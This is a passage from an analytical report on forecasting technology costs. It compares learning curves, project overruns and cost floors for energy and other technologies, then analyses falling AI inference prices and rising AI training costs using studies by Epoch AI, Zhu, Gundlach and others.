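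Ordinary learning rates combine the savings from building more units with the savings from building larger ones, because both increase total capacity. Wilson and colleagues therefore removed the savings from larger units and counted units instead of capacity. The R² was again 0.33, but the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance rose to 2.5%. Together with the R², those probabilities imply about 30 technologies in the first test and 15 in the second. Nuclear power was one of the outliers, with a strongly negative learning rate, so the correlation can't independently confirm the nuclear case.

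Size also correlates with complexity. In the same data, more expensive household and industrial equipment had many more parts, with an R² of 0.77. This makes it hard to tell whether small things get cheaper because they are small, because they are simple, or because makers produce so many of them. The reason may not matter much for a forecast, but it matters to anyone hoping to lower the cost of a complicated machine by making it smaller.

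### How far large projects overrun

Large projects also miss their own estimates. Bent Flyvbjerg, a management professor at Oxford, and his colleagues have collected records of 16,000 projects. The average nuclear plant among them cost 120% more than planned after inflation and took 65% longer, according to energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, which quotes Flyvbjerg's 2023 book. Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail* ranks solar, wind, power grids, fossil-fuel plants and roads among the easiest projects, and nuclear plants, Olympic Games, IT, hydropower and defence among the hardest.

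Researchers at Boston University found a similar result for energy. According to AEA's *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar*, they studied 662 projects, including power plants above one megawatt and transmission lines longer than 10 kilometres. The average project cost 40% more than expected and finished almost two years late. Nuclear plants overran their budgets by 102.5% on average, or $1.56 billion each.

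The average overrun understates the risk because a few projects go far over budget. Among IT projects, 18% ran more than 50% over budget, and those overran by 447% on average, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. IT projects need no steel or concrete, so their place near nuclear plants in the ranking suggests that one-off work contributes more to overruns than physical size does.

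In Wilson and colleagues' data on 350 power projects, larger hydro, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants tended to have larger cost overruns, while larger solar and wind plants tended to have smaller ones. A larger solar farm mostly contains more copies of the same panel, so its builders get more practice.

An overrun compares a project with its own estimate, so it can't show whether the next project will be cheaper. It does suggest a way to correct estimates, and Flyvbjerg advises planners to start from the final costs of similar finished projects. The first estimate for Vogtle, a nuclear plant in Georgia, was $14 billion, and adding the average nuclear overrun raises it to about $31 billion. The last figure for the plant's cost was $35 billion, though that includes inflation. Vogtle may be in the database used to calculate the average, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

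Two of the six cases don't fit the rule about size well. South Korean reactors were large and built on site, yet they became cheaper for a time, if the country's unaudited figures are right. Cultured meat has not become cheap, even though a hamburger is a small product that a factory would make millions of times. The difficulty is in the tank, where packing in more cells or using a bigger tank changes several other things at once, as in the model above. Drug makers already knew much of this in 2019, so a forecaster could have asked them.

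### Cost floors that gave way

Anyone can calculate a cost floor from the materials in a product, but it depends on the current design. Hsieh and colleagues set their 2019 floor for battery prices too high because they assumed that carmakers would keep using the same cathode.

A floor for solar panel prices based on 2001 silicon use would have misled forecasters in the same way. Panels then needed 18 grams of silicon per watt. Even at $7 a kilogram, that much silicon would cost as much as a watt of finished panel did in Europe in late 2026. Manufacturers got below that floor by using less silicon per watt.

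The cost of coal power could not fall below the cost of the coal, and the main way to use less coal is to turn more of its energy into electricity. The best heat cycles in common use could in theory convert about 46%, but losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that to about 32%. American plants have averaged 32% to 34% since the 1960s. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by 23%, but since fuel is a little under half of the total cost, electricity would become only about a tenth cheaper.

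The floor also moves with the price of coal. McNerney and colleagues tested 130 years of inflation-adjusted coal prices and could not tell them apart from a random walk with no trend. They think trading explains this, because anyone who foresaw a steady rise would buy and store coal until the expected gain disappeared. Between 1968 and 1978, the rise in coal prices alone would have made electricity from coal 64% more expensive. Way and colleagues report that coal, oil and gas cost about the same after inflation as they did 140 years ago, while solar, wind and batteries have been getting about 10% cheaper a year for decades.

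A cost floor is therefore more credible when makers can neither replace the expensive input nor use much less of it. Lithium-ion batteries did not meet this condition in 2019, because a cathode without nickel or cobalt was already on sale. Whether cultured meat meets it is still unknown and depends on whether cells can live on a cheaper feed. Humbird's estimate appeared only in 2021, after many companies' target dates for selling cultured meat had passed.

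### Whether the causes could continue

Asking what lowered the cost in the past is the most informative of the seven questions and the hardest to answer at the time. Coal power is the clearest example. Better efficiency accounts for 55% of the fall in the cost of its electricity between 1902 and 1970, and running plants for more of the year accounts for another 26%. Efficiency and running time both have upper limits, and average efficiency stopped rising around 1960, a decade before costs began to rise. A forecaster who split the cost into its parts could have seen that four fifths of the past saving came from sources that were running out.

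Nuclear power's early savings had similarly run out, because builders could move beyond small demonstration plants only once. The limits on fusion were much harder to see, because researchers did not discover the heat losses that later slowed progress until after the 1976 plan.

Costs can keep falling long after a design matures. Gambhir and colleagues describe a common pattern in which one design becomes dominant and firms then improve the factory more than the product. They date the end of the experimental period for silicon panels to the mid-1980s. Prices have since fallen more than fiftyfold, and much of the saving came from better and more automated manufacturing.

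DNA sequencing is the exception to this rule. By 2007 the older Sanger method had little room left to get cheaper, so the causes of its past cost declines could not continue. Then new machines replaced it, and the cost fell faster than before. When a method is running out of improvements, a forecast's range should widen in both directions, because the cost may stall or a new method may suddenly lower it.

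### Cases chosen by their results

These six technologies are a poor sample for judging how well the seven questions work. Solar panels were included because they are famous for becoming cheap, and fusion and cultured meat because they are famous for not doing so. A fair test would start with every technology that people were forecasting in, say, 1980, answer the questions for each, and only then look at the results. Nobody has done this for these seven questions.

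Hindsight also affects the answers. Knowing the later price makes it easy to write "yes" for whether the causes could continue for solar panels in 2005. Someone filling in the table in 2008, after four years without a fall in price, might have written "unclear". Hindsight has less effect on the answers about sales, size and length of record, because two people working separately would probably agree on them.

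The seven questions overlap. A technology that nobody sells will usually also have no measured prices and no long record, so that one fact counts against fusion and cultured meat three times. With seven overlapping questions and only six cases, many different weightings would separate the forecasts that held from those that failed equally well. Adding up the yeses is therefore not a valid way to calculate a probability.

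The larger studies have a selection problem too. Lafond and colleagues took most of their 51 cost records from experience curves that other researchers had published, kept only products whose production was growing, and warn of a "strong sample bias". They also left out DNA sequencing, one of the most dramatic cost declines on record, because they had no production data for it. They think such selection almost certainly produced the familiar 20% learning rate from early studies. This matters because planners use similar rates for plants that nobody has built, such as small reactors and fusion machines.

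Suppose 100 technologies reach the prototype stage, 30 go on sale, and 25 of those get steadily cheaper. A database of products on sale would show costs falling in 25 of 30 cases, or 83%, but a prototype's chance of going on sale and getting steadily cheaper is 25%. Studies of learning rates by size or complexity also leave out technologies that fail before several units are sold or installed, because no one can calculate a rate for them. Overrun statistics similarly leave out cancelled projects such as NuScale's in Idaho, which never had a final cost to compare with its estimate.

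## The price of running AI models

Companies that sell access to AI language models usually bill by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of a word long. The customer pays for inference, which means running a model that the company has already trained. At $5 per million tokens, writing a 750-word answer costs about half a cent.

Token prices are easy to look up, but a token is a poor unit for a cost curve because some models are far more capable than others, and some write many more tokens to answer the same question. Reasoning models, which OpenAI began selling in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, and customers pay for the tokens used in that reasoning too. A model that charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens costs five times as much per answer.

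Researchers have therefore tried to measure the price of a fixed level of performance, a kind of quality-adjusted price. They mostly agree that it is falling, but their estimates of the rate range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

The best-known estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. It measures the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. Many models can run at several settings, and letting a model reason for longer usually costs more and gives better answers. For each date, the paper therefore finds the cheapest combination of model and setting that reaches the score. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year, a 13-fold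 fall.

Costs fall at different rates on different tests. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the yearly drop at 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline can also be uneven. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the cost changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

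Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, got a slower fall with a similar unit. They counted the tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest price on offer at the time, using archived price pages from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted an equation to the results:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b · score + c · time

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score:

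| Benchmark | Fall in cost a year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME practice papers (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

Epoch's 13-fold figure is well inside the mathematics range and just outside the science range. The software estimate uses only 13 data points, and its range includes a rise in cost. This uncertainty matters because software repair is closer to paid work than exam questions are.

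The two groups' data also cover different periods, and Gundlach and colleagues' data ended before the sharp price drops of mid-2026. Both groups found that prices fall fastest for newly reached levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 31-fold fall a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores and a 1.7-fold fall among those with the lowest.

The price of running a model can also be measured per correct answer. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Erol, El and colleagues, defines this as the expected cost of getting one correct solution, so if a 10-cent attempt succeeds half the time, a correct solution costs 20 cents. Gundlach and colleagues report that, by this measure, the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

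### An index of posted prices

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for AI, like those statistical agencies use to measure inflation. It covers 21,024 posted prices for text and code models and averages over the whole market, whereas Epoch tracks the cheapest option.

The simplest index follows each model's own price from month to month. It fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. AI companies seldom cut the price of a model that is already on sale. Instead they launch a better one at a similar price, and the index does not capture the improvement.

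To count the improvement, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale and fitted this equation:

log(price per token) = a + b · capability + d(month)

Here b is how much more the market charges for a more capable model, and d(month) is the price level in each month with capability held constant. This index fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% range from 10% to 59%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the index fell only because buyers got better models for their money. Zhu also cites an OECD index, adjusted for quality in a broadly similar way, that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or roughly 2.4-fold a year.

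Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall.

Zhu then estimated the price of completed tasks by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. Zhu could not tell from the results whether the price had gone up or down. In logarithms, the estimated price rose by 0.79 a year in one version and fell by 0.48 in another, and the uncertainty range in every version included zero change.

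Zhu says that this series of task prices cannot test Epoch's result. The token counts were measured only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so the calculation would miss any model that became more concise during the year. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest option in Epoch's data, which leaves out most of the models that produced the 13-fold fall.

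The token index can't test it either, because the index tracks the price per token, not the cost of an answer. A new model might have the same price per token but need only a tenth of the tokens to reach the same score, which would cut the cost of the answer to a tenth. Looking only at the cheapest models in Zhu's data doesn't clearly narrow the gap. The lowest token price among models above the January 2025 median capability fell by 37% a year, slightly less than the index. Among models in the top quarter it fell by 57% a year, but that figure is very uncertain.

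### A $1 task after three years

When prices fall this fast, small differences in the yearly rate soon lead to large differences in price. The first three rows below apply a constant yearly fall to a task that costs $1 today. The last two use Roodman and Bye's finding that the price of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. They give only those two rates, so the fourth row assumes the quarterly fall shrinks evenly between them and then stays at 32%.

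| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 7.7 cents | 0.6 cents | 0.05 cents |
| 5-fold a year | 20 cents | 4 cents | 0.8 cents |
| 1.7-fold a year | 59 cents | 35 cents | 20 cents |
| New score, fall slows from 66% to 32% a quarter | 2.6 cents | 0.3 cents | 0.06 cents |
| Two-year-old score, 32% a quarter | 21 cents | 4.6 cents | 1 cent |

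The slowdown in price declines barely changes the three-year price forecast for a newly reached score, because the steep early declines offset the slower later ones. For a task that models could already do two years ago, it changes the forecast about twentyfold. If the decline kept slowing at the same proportional rate, the older task would still cost about 9 cents after three years. Forecasters therefore need to know how old a capability is before choosing a rate of decline.

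Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up. Du (below) gives evidence for this from token prices.

### Headline rates

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls "about 10x every 12 months". That rate is in the middle of the careful estimates, but his example doesn't support it. He said the price per token had dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and GPT-4o at $5, a sixfold fall in fourteen months. The much smaller GPT-4o mini cost $0.15, 1/200 of GPT-4's price, but it was weaker than GPT-4o.

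Epoch AI itself published a wider range in 2025. It found that token prices for models matching a given score on six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. People repeated the 900-fold figure. At that rate, a $1 price would fall to about a billionth of a dollar in three years. Epoch warned that the fastest drops had all come in the latest year and might not last. Gundlach and colleagues think their lower figures are due partly to counting all the tokens a model uses, since reasoning models often have a low price per token but generate many tokens. Their analysis also started later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and included almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

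Measuring price declines with an old test can also produce a dramatic number. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Epoch AI Data Show a 99.5% Drop in Prices* reported the fall between March 2023 and February 2025 for models scoring at least 86 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Prices fell 200-fold in 23 months, or about 16-fold a year. That period ended 21 months before the article appeared.

Another problem with old tests is that their questions leak into the text that companies train models on. A small, cheap model that has seen the questions can pass the threshold without being as capable as the expensive model it seems to replace, so the price of "the same" performance appears to fall sharply. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Nine could be tested, and six of those behaved differently for models from different years. Leaked questions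 would cause this, but so could other changes. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it cut the yearly fall in the index from 59% to 32% under one way of handling measurement error. Under the most cautious way, it cut the fall from 40% to 29%, a change that could be due to chance. Epoch's estimate uses a different method, so these corrections don't apply directly to it.

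The starting price affects the measured decline as much as the choice of test does. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first reasoning model. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek offered R1, a rival reasoning model, at $0.55, 27 times less. A price curve that starts at o1's launch includes the loss of OpenAI's temporary premium, much as the early solar curve included the shift away from satellite buyers. Roodman and Bye's best-known example has a similar starting point. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is six times Roodman and Bye's average rate.

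### Comparison with sequencing and batteries

Roodman and Bye say AI prices fell four times as fast as DNA sequencing prices, six times as fast as computing prices and 18 times as fast as lithium battery prices. These are ratios of logarithmic rates, so the price of a given score fell by the same factor in one year as sequencing costs did in four, or battery prices in 18.

The comparison with sequencing uses an average over more than twenty years, including long stretches when costs barely moved. In its fastest four and a half years, from October 2007 to April 2012, the cost of sequencing fell 4.8-fold a year. AI prices still fell faster than that, but only 1.6 times as fast on a log scale, rather than four times. In the year after October 2007, the recorded cost of a genome fell 21-fold, faster than Epoch's average for AI.

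The curves also measure different things. Epoch tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while the sequencing and battery series are averages across laboratories or buyers. Averages fall more slowly than the lowest price when a few sellers cut prices faster than the rest. According to TechSpot, the computing data in the comparison end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973, while the AI data begin only in 2023, with rougher estimates for earlier years. Three years of AI prices may resemble the steep part of the sequencing curve, before the easy improvements ran out.

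### Why bills rise while prices fall

At Epoch's rate, a company that spent $1,000 on a thousand AI tasks last year could buy the same tasks for $77 today. Many customers spend more anyway, partly because they don't keep buying the same thing.

The newest models cost much more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, though the estimate is based on only five to seven record-holders per test. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much of it, the better answer costs ten times as much. Customers who always want the best model pay that higher price. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

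Some of the progress in AI has come from this extra spending. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. The difference was much smaller on the software and competition mathematics tests.

In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI described how reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, while any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the extra running cost is a lasting burden, because customers pay it on every use, unlike the cost of training. Epoch replied that the cost of reaching a given capability falls so fast that the burden may not last long. Both can be right, because each capability becomes cheaper to run over time, but the next one starts out expensive.

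Du's price records appear to show the same split. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest group of models and every 1.55 years for the middle group, but flagship prices had almost no trend. Part of this result comes from Du's definition of a flagship as any model costing more than $5 per million input tokens, since a model whose price drops below $5 leaves the group.

Cheaper models also create new uses. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* describes a project in which a model read about ten thousand scientific papers to check whether each had reused certain data. This cost a little over $100 in August 2026. In March it would have cost several thousand dollars, and the team would have checked only a sample. Economists call this kind of increase in use the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam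 engines had increased the use of coal. AI agents add to the effect because they call a model many times to carry out a long task, without a person typing each request.

Running the model is also only part of the cost of finished work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real tasks involve retries, extra software and somebody who checks the result. Suppose a task needs $1 of AI and $5 of a person's time to check it. A 13-fold fall in the AI price lowers the total by 15%, from $6 to $5.08. Similarly, once panels became a small part of the cost of a solar plant, further falls in their price had less effect on the total.

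### Algorithms, hardware and margins

The price of reaching a given score can fall because chips do more computing for the money, better algorithms need less computing, or sellers accept a smaller margin.

Gundlach and colleagues separated the effects of hardware, algorithms and competition by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms offer the same open model, so none can charge much more than the cost of the chips for long. The price of a given score should therefore fall for open models mainly because of technical progress. The researchers used an existing estimate that hardware improvements cut the cost of a given amount of computing by 30% a year. They attributed the rest of the fall in open-model prices to algorithms, and the difference between open models and the whole market to competition.

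Their figures give this split, in which the three factors multiply to the total:

| Yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice papers |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| **Total** | **5.3-fold** | **11.7-fold** |

Algorithms contribute about the same on both tests, and nearly all the extra speed in mathematics comes from the factor labeled competition. This factor is the least certain, because the ranges around the estimates for open and closed models overlap a good deal, and companies with closed models may have made faster technical progress in mathematics.

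Some algorithmic gains come from using only part of a model for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, but uses only 37 billion of them per token. Du calculates that this cuts the computing per token 18-fold. Companies also train small models on the answers of large ones, and store parameters with fewer digits so that chips can process them faster.

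Du credits hardware with almost none of the fall in price. Du's method attributes to technology everything that chips don't explain, including lower margins, so it can't show how much of the fall is due to algorithms. Hardware seems to matter in more recent data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work, through some mixture of better-designed chips and better software.

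### The objection that prices are subsidised

AI companies have raised enormous sums from investors, and many lose money. Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, argued that prices may have fallen partly because companies sell below cost. He expected the price curve to be much flatter if their losses were added back.

A steady subsidy doesn't change how fast prices fall. If a company always charges half of what a model costs to run, its prices and costs fall at the same rate. Only a growing subsidy or a shrinking margin makes prices fall faster than costs. Suppose a price falls 13-fold a year for three years, or about 2,200-fold in all, while the seller goes from charging five times its running cost to charging half of it. The change in margin accounts for a factor of ten, so the cost has still fallen about 220-fold, or sixfold a year. But if the same change in margin happened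 in a single year, it would explain most of a 13-fold fall. Changes in subsidy can therefore badly distort price trends measured over short periods.

Company-wide losses are also weak evidence of losses on each answer. Epoch AI's analysis of press reports suggests that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments (*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, 2025). A company can make a profit each time it runs a model and still lose money overall because of its research spending. Outsiders can't tell which companies do without published costs for each model.

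Open-weight models are the best available check on whether subsidies explain falling prices. Their price at a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both tests for which Gundlach and colleagues had enough data. Some firms that run open models may also be selling at a loss, so Gundlach and colleagues excluded offers priced at zero. But subsidies would have to keep growing at dozens of competing firms to produce this trend.

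There is good evidence that margins have shrunk. According to Du, OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, and the price of reasoning dropped 27-fold once DeepSeek entered the market. Du takes this as proof that the premium had reflected market power and not cost, because otherwise nobody could have charged $0.55 at a profit. That conclusion depends on DeepSeek having been profitable at that price, and the subsidy objection is that it may not have been.

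Once sellers charge close to cost, prices cannot fall faster than costs, and prices may rise if investors stop covering losses. Chinese solar manufacturers are in this position in 2026.

### Prices in 2026

The estimates for 2026 look contradictory at first. Zhu's index was flat from January to July, but CatalystNeuro found that the cost of a given level of performance fell 56-fold between February and August, from $1.22 to $0.022 a task. CatalystNeuro used costs per task measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

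The two figures measure different things, since one averages the token prices of hundreds of models and the other tracks the lowest price of doing a task. Timing may matter too, because GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in Epoch's 725-fold example, came out mid-year, and Zhu notes that a new model can enter the index a month after its launch. Adding August would raise the yearly fall in the index from 40% to 52%. Zhu left August out because its prices came from a different source, and the change of source alone could have moved the index.

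Existing models' prices hardly changed from July to August, and 72% of the 203 models that Zhu could follow kept the same price. Prices remain high at the top of the market. Anthropic's most capable generally available model, Claude Fable, costs $50 per million output tokens, ten times as much as its small Haiku 4.5.

### The seven questions applied to AI prices

The forecast to test is that the price of a given AI capability will keep falling about tenfold a year. Because the fall slows with age, the answers differ between a score that models have only just reached and one they first reached two or more years ago:

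| | New score | Older score |
|---|---|---|
| On sale or in routine use | Yes | Yes |
| Same unit throughout | Partly | Partly |
| Long record | No | No |
| Small and repeated | Yes | Yes |
| Far above any credible floor | Yes | Unclear |
| Measured figures | Yes | Yes |
| Causes can continue | Partly | Unclear |

AI models resemble solar panels and batteries more than nuclear reactors in most of these respects. Customers pay real prices for them, and a company produces billions of answers, each with a small computation. The company can also replace a model with a better one in months, without rebuilding anything on the customer's site.

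The short price record is the weakest part of a forecast of what AI models will cost to run. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, when three years of data are used to forecast three years ahead, misjudging the trend adds as much expected squared error as all the future shocks combined. Technologies that improve quickly also tend to have larger shocks, as memory chips did.

The price floor is unknown because nobody knows how small a model can be and still reach a given score. Gundlach and colleagues found that their lowest-scoring group got cheaper by only 1.7-fold a year, close to the rate at which AI models have become more energy-efficient. This is what one would expect if most of the savings from smaller models and thinner margins had already happened, and prices were now falling mainly because each answer needs less energy. The floor would then still be falling, but much more slowly than the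 headlines suggest.

The closest precedent may be DNA sequencing in 2012. Like running AI models, it was already on sale, done repeatedly and well measured, yet extending its recent cost trend predicted a three-cent genome by 2022. Forecasters who did this would have mistaken the pace of one burst of improvement for the normal pace.

Altman's rate of a ten-fold fall in price each year has held up so far. It implies a 32-fold fall from January 2025 to July 2026. Over the same period, Epoch's average rate gives a 47-fold fall, and Gundlach and colleagues' rates would give 12-fold for science and 40-fold for mathematics. Only customers who kept switching to the cheapest suitable model saved that much. Those who stayed with the same model paid about 7% less each year.

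## The cost of training AI models

A given level of AI performance has become much cheaper to buy, but the largest models have become far more expensive to train. To train one, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model's parameters adjust to huge amounts of text and other data. Most forecasts predict that training costs will keep rising. Forecasters of AI capabilities depend on these cost forecasts because models trained with more computing have generally performed better.

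### What the cost includes

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated what OpenAI spent on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The answer depends on what they counted:

| Unit | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final training run: hardware wear and electricity | $40 million |
| Hardware wear for the final run and all experiments | $90 million |
| The same, plus electricity and research staff | roughly $140–190 million |
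| Buying all the hardware | $800 million |

The third row is calculated from their finding that hardware wear made up 47% to 64% of the total cost of developing four leading models. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49%.

The $40 million is an amortised cost, which charges the run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come out. In simplified form:

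hardware cost of a run = value of the hardware at the start × years of use × 0.32

A chip worth $30,000 at the start of a three-month training run adds about $2,400 to the run's amortised cost. A company that wants to start training large models has to pay the full $30,000, so the purchase price is the better guide to who can compete. Renting the same chips at public cloud prices would cost about twice the amortised figure on average, though most developers own their chips or rent them on private terms.

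The final run is also a small part of research spending. A company first runs experiments at various scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they joined the stock market:

| Company | Research computing over a year | Share spent on final runs |
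|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, and Denain and Wu's estimate of what those models cost to train spans a tenfold range.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost is probably the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company stated in its technical report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people compared it with American companies' total spending on AI.

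V3 looks much more expensive by other measures. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. At the H100's 2023 price of $30,000, with Cottier and colleagues' allowances for servers and networking, the cluster would have cost about $124 million. If the final run took the same share of research computing as at the three companies above, the research behind it cost between $25 million and $58 million, excluding staff.

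The fairest comparison is with GPT-4's final run at cloud prices, which would be about $80 million if the average ratio applies. On that estimate, V3's run 21 months later cost about one-fourteenth as much. DeepSeek may also have saved on experiments by learning from other companies' results. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern among companies that trail the leaders. MiniMax fits it, with a higher share for final runs, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

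### Recent models and yearly budgets

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train, according to Epoch AI. One method multiplied 246 million H100-hours by a rent of about $2. The other added up hardware wear and electricity, and gave the same total. But both start from the same 246 million hours, which Epoch AI inferred from vague public statements by xAI, so the agreement doesn't check the least certain number.

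The most advanced model doesn't always have the most expensive final run. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when it practises tasks such as mathematics and coding. New post-training methods let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the earlier computing. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of post-training could replace $180 million of a $200 million first stage. Developing these methods took many experiments, and OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while a cost curve based only on final runs would show a fall.

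Company computing budgets have grown faster than the published costs of individual training runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That spending includes inference, the computing used to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, less in total than it spent in that single quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

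### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues calculated the amortised cost of training 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most computing when it came out. Costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

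Their trend implies a cost of about $310 million by July 2025, and Grok 4 cost more than that. But the record did not rise over the following year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run was still only about ten times as expensive as GPT-4's, while the trend implies 18 times, or about $740 million. From GPT-4 to July 2026, the record grew 2.0-fold to 2.1-fold a year, at the bottom of the projected range. With a month to go, no public estimate is near $1 billion.

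The projection is about twice as high as published estimates, but the gap may be due more to secrecy than to lower spending. Epoch AI's public summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, although companies have released many stronger models since. If OpenAI put half of its $50 billion for 2026 into research and a tenth of that half into final runs, those runs would cost $2.5 billion in total, and one of them could easily cost more than $1 billion. The projection may therefore be too low for what companies really spent, though nobody outside OpenAI can check either fraction.

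A forecast that assumed faster growth would have missed the published estimates by more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, costs would have risen from GPT-4's level to about $2.6 billion by July 2026. Cottier and colleagues' rate rises to about 3-fold if they leave out models trained on Google's chips, whose cost they had to estimate because Google didn't sell them. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected companies to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, but Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final runs for released models in 2024 cost about $500 million in total.

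Hardware costs have grown more slowly than the cost of training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware in leading clusters became 1.9 times as expensive each year between 2019 and 2025. Runs also lasted about 1.4 times as long each year, so each run used up more of its cluster's value. Together these give 2.7-fold annual growth, which is enough to explain the 2.4-fold annual growth in run costs estimated by Cottier and colleagues. The paper also cites rising staff costs, but their estimate doesn't include staff.

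### Chips, rents and memory

AI chips have become better value, but the gains have come in bursts and mostly from new chip models. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and a dollar spent on that chip bought only about 25% more performance over three years. These figures use the chips' specified performance, which real training seldom reaches.

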